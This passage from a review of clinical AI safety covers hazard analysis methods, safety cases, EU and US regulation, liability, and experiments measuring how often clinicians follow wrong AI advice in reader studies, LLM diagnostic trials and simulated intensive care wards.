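Even with a more reliable connection, the reading would go out of date whenever someone disconnects the sensor to move the patient. To handle this, the analysts could require the screen to show the time of each reading, and the AI to withhold advice once the pressure reading is more than, say, five minutes old. They would then have to analyse the new rule, because a busy doctor may take a missing recommendation to mean that the dose needs no change. The system should therefore alert the nurse and state on screen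 that it is giving no recommendation because the reading is old.

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied STPA to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Their control structure covered bedside care, the committees that request alerts and the IT team that writes them. Three or four people maintain the VA's roughly 4,000 alert rules, and they usually learn that a rule has broken only when a clinician reports it. Clinicians can also lack feedback, like the doctor in the example. If a clinician types a drug's name into a free-text box, the software cannot check it for dangerous interactions and the screen shows no warning of this, so the clinician may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

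A rule that helps one department can also endanger patients in another. One VA rule updates a patient's dosing weight after every new measurement, which helps on wards where doctors forget to enter it. But cancer specialists need that weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, and the rule made their treatment plans inaccurate until someone reviewed them by hand.

Thomas and colleagues found no effective hazard analysis by the VA or its software vendor. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that this is common among developers of products with machine learning, who seldom use STPA or similar methods.

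### How staff really do the work

An STPA diagram usually shows how designers expect control to work. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from what staff do on ordinary days. Analysts talk to staff, divide the work into activities, and record the conditions for each. *Opportunities to Improve Nutrition for Patients in Hospital After Discharge* lists these conditions as inputs, preconditions, resources, time constraints and controls. For giving insulin, the input might be a high blood sugar reading, the precondition a prescription, and the control a hospital protocol.

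The analysts then look at how each activity varies and how the variations combine. A doctor who is slow to prescribe or a nurse who is short of time may cause no trouble alone, but together they can delay a patient's insulin for hours. Analysts using STPA might list "nurse starts insulin without a prescription" as a possible unsafe action, while those using FRAM would find out whether nurses do this, and why.

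The SAM project, part of a University of York programme on assuring autonomy, studied a proposed insulin pump for intensive care that would set its own dose. The team first used FRAM to model how staff give infusions without such a pump. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson, Habli and colleagues, 2020) describes seven areas of activity. Staff sometimes gave a drug before the doctor had prescribed it. They decided which drugs to give first, double-checked with varying thoroughness, and sometimes used a drip site that showed early signs of infection. A design based only on the written procedure would not have accounted for these practices.

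Furniss and colleagues did not classify these departures as good or bad, since staff need some freedom when demands conflict. *Nurses as a source of system-level resilience* (Vos, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) also attributes some departures from infusion policy to nurses' clinical judgement. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observers compared 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts with the doctor's order and local policy. They found discrepancies in 53% and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%. A pump that strictly enforced every order and policy would therefore interrupt many harmless infusions, and nurses would probably learn to work around it.

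The project turned these findings into demands on the pump's design. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* illustrates four of them:

| Issue | Situation | What the pump should do |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | The patient's blood sugar does not respond to insulin | Predict that it will lose control, raise an alarm, and show the nurse the reason, the doses so far and its forecast |
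| Variation in practice | The doctor gives a spoken order and will write the prescription later | Let the nurse override the need for an electronic order, then remind the doctor to complete it |
| Automation bias | Sepsis means the patient needs tighter control than usual, and the pump does not detect this | Explain its decisions to staff trained to recognise its likely mistakes |
| Supervision | The pump rates a change of dosing scale as 70% likely to be right | Make the change and mark it as uncertain |

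The handover demand is the strongest safeguard, because the pump has to detect the problem and alert staff. The remedy for automation bias relies on a nurse noticing when a machine that is usually right makes a mistake, and people are bad at this. The uncertainty marker appears only after the pump has started the change, so it helps only if someone sees it in time.

In 2022 Mark Sujan and other members of the project reported on 26 interviews with patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about the same imagined pump. They concluded that assurance should cover the whole clinical system and that developers needed to know existing safety standards better. In a publication with the same title as the York guidance, Sujan adds that hospitals should check whether AI increases workload in some situations, give staff chances to practise the skills it takes over, and consider whether it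 will keep staff away from patients.

Later researchers have applied FRAM to other parts of healthcare. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* used it to find warning signs that hospitals could monitor when people who take insulin move between services. The study found that the method was useful but time-consuming, and that its results were specific to one setting.

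Another York team, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), applied the approach to a robot and included the patient's own mistakes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that would hold women with little upper-body strength in position for a mammogram, which staff cannot do because of the X-rays. The team mapped the procedure with radiographers, engineers and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. They looked for technical faults with the SHARD method, which uses prompts such as "omission", "early" and "late", and then used STPA to look for human mistakes.

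Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or misunderstanding, without any component failing. The radiographer might take the X-ray before the patient's posture had settled. The patient might move before the robot's arms had returned to a safe position, or not mention that she was in pain. In response, the team changed the requirements. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within one second, but now it must first confirm that the patient is ready and her posture is valid. Read literally, the new requirement could block a command to reposition a patient who has slumped, so it needs its own analysis, as the withheld recommendation did.

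### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use and breaks it into smaller claims. An argument connects each smaller claim to evidence. For the vasopressor AI, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for adults with septic shock in one unit, provided an intensive care doctor approves each dose. A smaller claim might be that doctors will not act on its advice when the blood pressure reading is out of date.

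Engineers could support the smaller claim by cutting the connection in a test and confirming that the AI withholds its advice. Researchers could then test in a simulation whether doctors understand the on-screen message. Neither test would measure how often the connection fails on the ward. A reviewer can spot that gap because the safety case lays out each step from evidence to claim.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York have published two methods for building safety cases. Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from 2021, covers the machine learning component in six stages: its scope, its safety requirements, the data, training, testing and deployment. Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), from 2022, covers the whole system, including where it will operate, the dangerous situations that could arise there, and what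 it does outside its intended conditions. For an insulin pump, engineers could use AMLAS to argue that the software chooses doses accurately enough, and SACE to argue that the pump hands over safely when it cannot control the patient's blood sugar.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. The study defined four hazardous decisions and counted how often clinicians had made them at 984,269 decision points in past intensive care records.

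| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

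Clinicians made hazardous decisions at 21,489 points, and the AI Clinician recommended them at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for such decisions, which lowered its count to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians'. The gain was modest because a penalty discourages hazardous decisions but does not forbid them. Each hazard is defined by recorded values, so a simple rule could block every such recommendation. However, a complete ban would be wrong for some patients, such as those with a brain injury who need high blood pressure.

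The comparison with clinicians is also uncertain. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so some of these decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes after decisions they classed as unsafe, and they left out AMLAS's data and deployment stages. The retrospective test would not catch the stale reading in the earlier example, because a dose increase looks safe when the recorded pressure is 52.

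### What approval bodies ask about the human part

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A vasopressor AI that did not show the age of its data would probably not comply, even if it had a prominent override button.

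These obligations do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards were late. Uses on a separate list, such as emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment must comply from 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

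Device makers had lobbied for an exemption, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that legislators kept medical devices under both the AI Act and the existing device rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could still change this by amending the list of product laws to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Legislators did move machinery, including factory robots, to a separate route, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

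The US exemption for some decision support, which the FDA's 2026 guidance explains, depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to do this, which would count against exempting a vasopressor AI. Software that analyses medical images, such as a mammography program, cannot qualify for the exemption.

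The European Commission gives the clinician's role less weight when deciding what to regulate. Its draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk AI, not as a reason to exempt a system from that category, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The final version had not appeared by 20 November 2026. Hospitals will have to ensure that the staff who oversee high-risk AI are competent to do so, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

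Regulators also expect device makers to test their products with users. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of users perform the critical tasks in realistic conditions. A design flaw that misleads 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but a flaw that misleads 1% has only a 14% chance. The test also covers only the situations the designers stage. They would discover that doctors overlook stale data only if they included a stale reading, and they would probably include one only if a hazard analysis had identified the danger.

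### Who answers for the AI's errors?

Giving clinicians the power to override an AI also makes it easier to blame them. In 2024 Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. On their account, the clinician only quickly checks the AI's recommendation, without enough understanding or control to do so effectively, while the law still treats the decision as the clinician's. The doctor who accepted the stale recommendation is in this position.

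In a negligence case, a court compares the doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same circumstances, so a doctor who could not have known that a reading was old would have a good defence. But the doctor would still go through an investigation, and the patient would have to claim against someone else.

Employers also pay for many of these claims. An English hospital trust, for example, is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. This protects a doctor's savings, but not their professional record or their peace of mind after harming a patient. Manufacturers may bear more of the cost in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, patients would have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

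Another objection is that clinicians who faced no liability would have less reason to check the AI. This matters when they are able to check it, but the doctor at the workstation could not have found out how old the reading was, however careful they were. A fairer rule would hold clinicians responsible for errors they had the information and time to catch, and hold the maker or the hospital responsible for the rest. A control structure can help separate these two kinds of error, because it records what feedback each person received. Delegating cases to the AI would avoid the problem only if the hospital or the maker openly accepted responsibility for them.

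### What analysts can miss

The prompts in STPA and SHARD make analysts consider every action, but the analysts must think of the circumstances themselves. Someone who has never seen a nurse disconnect a pressure sensor may not think of stale data. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that SHARD depends on creative thinking, and that its findings lose value if engineers later depart from the analysed design. Thomas and colleagues warn that their list of unsafe actions is not exhaustive.

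These methods also give little information about how often hazards occur. Stefanakos and colleagues ranked hazards as high, medium, low or merely annoying by how serious the consequences might be. A hospital that could afford to fix only one of two serious hazards would need to measure on its own wards which happens more often.

The most direct check on a hazard analysis would be to collect incidents once the system is in use and count how many the analysts had foreseen. Few teams have done this. MammoBot has so far supported only a mannequin and a member of the research team. Thomas and colleagues studied a system already in use at the VA, but the check would be difficult there because the IT team's detailed logs disappear after 30 days, and the people who investigate harm to patients do not tell the team when an alert rule was to blame.

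## Controlled experiments on clinicians taking AI advice

Hazard analysts can foresee that a doctor might accept a wrong dose recommendation, but not how often this would happen. To measure this, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers and control the advice that comes with them.

### How the experiments work

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a study in which radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 75 with breast cancer and 75 without. They read the mammograms both unaided and with an approved AI tool that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100. On average, the radiologists were better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without when they used the AI.

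In a written-case trial, doctors read a patient's history, examination findings and test results, then write down the most likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what they would do next. The researchers choose at random which doctors may consult the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Graders who do not know which group a doctor was in score the answers.

Either design can include planted errors. A good AI tool makes too few mistakes in 40 cases to study, so researchers write wrong suggestions and present them as the AI's. The fairest method is to prepare two versions of each case, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, and show each clinician only one. This keeps differences in case difficulty from being mistaken for harm caused by the wrong advice.

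### Wrong advice about breast images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

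| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect sizes (r) were 0.93 to 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled images. However, the radiologists never worked without suggestions, so the gap combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Some wrong ratings would also make no difference to a patient, because BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 both mean that nothing suspicious is present.

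*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, added the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the same cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The errors were the tool's own, and according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 cases in the July 2026 analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers was 71% alone and 39% with the tool.

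Readers made slightly fewer fixations on the images of these missed cancers with the tool (0.44 a second) than without it (0.47). Such a small change can hardly explain a 32-point fall, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them.

The tool's false alarms did less harm. Of the 14 normal cases it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool marks any area that scores at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured them. A lower threshold could reduce missed cancers but would add marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

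### Does experience protect clinicians?

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used the fairer design with two versions of each case. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

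The ten junior residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when given a correct estimate and 45.3% when given a wrong one. On cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior residents did about as well with either, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The seniors' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the juniors, so the seniors seem to have recognised the errors.

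Experience protected these seniors much better than it protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of looking at images. A senior resident who reads "irregular mass with spiky edges" knows that a 10% risk of cancer is wrong, whereas a radiologist who is unsure whether an edge is spiky has less reason to reject the software's estimate. The reference answers also came from agreement between two radiologists, because the patients were invented and had no biopsies.

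Junior clinicians also have the most to gain when the advice is right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, cites a Taiwanese reader study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. A hospital that withheld AI from its juniors would protect them from its errors but lose much of its benefit.

How often clinicians follow wrong advice varies a great deal between experiments. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the right ones. In a study by Küper and colleagues,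 dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, while the nurses were judging short primary care cases. A hospital therefore cannot apply a rate from one profession or task to another.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can mislead doctors in a different way, because they give a fluent argument along with a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors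 in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors given flawed recommendations also listed the correct diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6).

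These averages cover all six cases. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases without them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read its recommendations. Twenty hours of training did not prevent doctors from being misled, but we can't tell whether it helped because the trial included no untrained doctors.

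*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings could reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI advice. In the study, 72 trained doctors reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

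The doctors with the warning signal scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be small. The earlier trial used a different model and different doctors, so this result does not show that the signal undid half of the 14-point loss found there.

The signal is in effect a second opinion from other models, so it can catch an error only if those models do not make the same one. Planted errors are a favorable test of the signal because ChatGPT did not make them. On a case that is hard for all LLMs, the three raters might make the same mistake as ChatGPT and show a green light. Different neural networks' errors did overlap heavily in the photograph experiment described earlier. A hospital should test such a signal on errors that the advising model made by itself before relying on it.

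General warnings about AI error need no extra models. In the experiments for *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified invented tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Because the samples and diseases were invented, participants could not use medical knowledge to spot a mistake, as doctors often can.

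### When the advice is mostly right

Appropriate reliance also means accepting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written and refined, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (2 to 30).

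Later trials found larger gains:

- **Trained doctors in Pakistan.** In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed a trial in which all had AI training and half could use an LLM.
- **A customised GPT-4.** Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used Goh and colleagues' cases with 70 doctors. The AI gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both.
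- **Complex kidney disease.** Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, diagnose difficult cases, and showed half of them GPT-5's suggestions after their first answer.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
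| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first) or 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the first three trials scored doctors' reasoning, while the kidney trial counted how often the right diagnosis was among a clinician's top three. In every row, the AI alone scored highest, so none of the teams met the test of complementarity. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, the gap between AI-assisted doctors and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

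The gain in Pakistan was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Every doctor in the trial had received the AI training and only access to the LLM varied, so the trial does not show how much the training contributed, although the researchers take the gain as evidence of a critical need for AI education. Measuring the effect of training would require assigning it at random. The unaided doctors also scored far lower than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement.

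Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the redesigned tool, because unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone scored about the same as in Goh and colleagues' trial. The comparison is suggestive, but Everett and colleagues' participants also had more experience with generative AI, and doctors were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

Clinicians in the kidney trial missed much of the benefit of GPT-5's advice because they often did not use it when it was right. In 178 answers the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and clinicians corrected 85 of them (48%), compared with 10% for the dermatologists. Incorrect advice rarely did harm. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

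### Cardiologists with real patient records

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the test results of 107 consecutive patients who might have an inherited heart condition, instead of written cases, which contain what an author thought relevant. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One worked alone, and the other could read an assessment by AMIE, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ask it questions.

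Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were AMIE-assisted preferred the assisted one for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and important omissions in 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones.

The cardiologists judged that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, it described abnormal muscle in the heart wall that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it took a difference between two measurements of a patient's heart function as a sign that one was wrong. AMIE did not have the test dates, and the cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had received treatment between the two tests. A cardiologist who accepted AMIE's reasoning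 might have discarded a correct result.

The specialists compared the two groups of cardiologists but did not rate AMIE's own assessments against theirs, so the trial cannot show whether the team was better than AMIE alone. The trial had nine cardiologists, so a few strong or weak ones could also have affected the results.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than those named in these trials (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the scores for AI alone are out of date. Doctors' use of good AI advice may change more slowly, because it depends on whether they can recognise good advice. If so, better models will widen the performance gap between the AI alone and doctors who use it.

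### Explanations

An explanation might help doctors recognise good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

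| Format | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. For the list, the column counts only the top diagnosis.

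The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Perhaps a wrong diagnosis looks more credible at the top of a list because it seems to have been judged more likely than the other four.

Step-by-step reasoning looks like the best format, but some of its advantage may have come from GPT-4 giving better answers in that format. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the top diagnosis counted. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. Its advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

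### What the pooled studies show

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues later re-analysed, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, but they outperformed both when people alone were better at the task than the AI alone. Overall, neither providing explanations nor showing how confident the AI was led the combinations to outperform both.

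In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, the disappointing result for explanations varied with whether people learned if their answers were right. When people saw explanations but got no such feedback, the team performed 0.31 standard deviations below its better member (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it performed 0.30 above (−0.18 to 0.48), although that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true difference could be zero. Explanations plausibly help most when people can find out which ones come with wrong answers. Radiologists could learn this from biopsy results, but those arrive days or weeks after the reading and often go to somebody else.

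The pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned earlier found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's output with the case than after a first reading.

Pooled evidence on LLMs is much thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included ten studies from a search up to June 2025, but only two contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether the LLM helped or harmed accuracy. Two other results on combined scores for diagnosis and management gave a gain of 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1), though the effect expected in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. There was no overall difference in time. The search ended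 before the 2026 trials were published.

### Advice at once or after a first judgement?

A designer must choose whether clinicians see the AI's advice immediately or only after recording their own judgement. The pooled clinical studies favour showing it immediately. Everett and colleagues compared the two directly, with results in the same direction. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3.0 points higher than those who saw it second (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They were also slightly faster, though not significantly.

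The argument for having clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's advice is that it may help them catch the AI's errors. If the software misses a lump, a radiologist who has already marked it has a reason to question the result, but one who sees the result first may never mark it. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies that found this kind of anchoring. Recording the first judgement also lets a hospital count how often clinicians abandon correct judgements after seeing the AI's advice, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends.

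However, some clinicians may try less hard on their first answer when they know AI advice is coming. In the kidney trial, clinicians who knew that GPT-5's suggestions would follow gave the right diagnosis in their first answer 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the group with AI was somewhat less experienced.

The order in which the doctor and the AI answer can also bias the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers told the model to ignore those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. A safer design would withhold the doctor's answers from the model until it had given its own.

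Whether clinicians should see the AI's advice at once or make a first judgement without it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that seeing the advice at once makes them 3 percentage points more accurate when it is right and 30 points less accurate when it is wrong. Showing it at once then gives more correct answers only if the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in 11. The limit should be lower if the AI's errors are mostly missed cancers. None of the trials above measured both effects in the same clinicians, so a hospital would need its own data to find the limit. Without such data, when a miss could kill, an independent first judgement is safer if the clinician has time to make one.

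### From fixed cases to daily work

Experiments with planted errors measure the harm per wrong suggestion, not the total harm. If a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 30 points and the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, clinicians lose 0.6 points overall, which the benefit of right advice could easily outweigh. In the experiments above, either 12 of 40 suggestions or three of six were wrong. Errors this frequent may make clinicians more wary, and so better at resisting wrong advice, than they would be after months of reliable advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

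Reader studies also include far too many patients with disease to represent ordinary practice. Half the women in the 150-mammogram study had cancer. Dr Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), estimates that the figure in North American screening is around 0.4%. People miss more targets when targets are rare. A reader who expects cancer in every second image will search harder than one who has seen 200 normal images in a row, and may be less willing to believe software that reports nothing.

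Fixed cases also leave out information gathering. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI support. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations were no more accurate with its help (69.2%) than without it (69.8%). The result is fragile because there were only five patients, but a study using stored images could not have detected this variation between operators. Fixed cases also cannot measure patient outcomes, which require trials in routine care.

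Participants in these experiments nearly always work alone, so the results cannot show whether a nurse would question a wrong order or a pharmacist would refuse to dispense the drug. Colleagues can also make things worse, for example if a junior doctor presents the AI's wrong diagnosis to a consultant as their own. Experiments on simulated wards, with several clinicians treating one patient, can test whether colleagues catch such errors or pass them on.

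## Simulated wards with clinicians, AI and patient mannequins

In a mock ward, clinicians treat a mannequin that breathes and has a pulse, and an operator can change the readings on the monitor beside it. Researchers can give the clinicians dangerous advice without putting a patient at risk.

Simulated wards can include distractions that written cases leave out. In the emergency exercise from *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025), the mannequin could bleed and cry, and actors playing the patient's family yelled at the clinicians and interrupted them with questions. Because the mannequin's operator follows a script, every team faces the same emergency, which makes their performance easier to compare than in a real hospital.

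### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The retrospective test of the AI Clinician could not show whether doctors would follow a hazardous dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive care physicians, using invented recommendations instead of a real AI. Each physician made a ward round of six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician:

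1. read the chart and handover note, examined the mannequin and questioned a nurse, whom a researcher played using standard answers;
2. prescribed an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, and said whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion;
3. saw the AI's recommended doses on a screen, with four kinds of explanation;
4. prescribed again, and said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

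Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses, so 76 of the 228 trials had an unsafe recommendation. One was to give much more vasopressor to a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75 to 91) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37). The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Physicians asked for one in 36% of trials with safe advice, so counting the same way would raise the 29% to at least 36%. The 92% also assumes that a senior colleague would have been available and would have rejected the dose, but none took part.

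Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

Unsafe advice still influenced prescriptions. After seeing it, physicians changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Among the 19 physicians analysed in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a physician's first dose was typically 0.04 away from the group's average, so unsafe advice changed the dose by about twice the usual variation between physicians. The physicians it influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, but this safeguard depends on a senior doctor being available, including at night. Junior physicians asked much more often than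 senior ones (70% against 28%).

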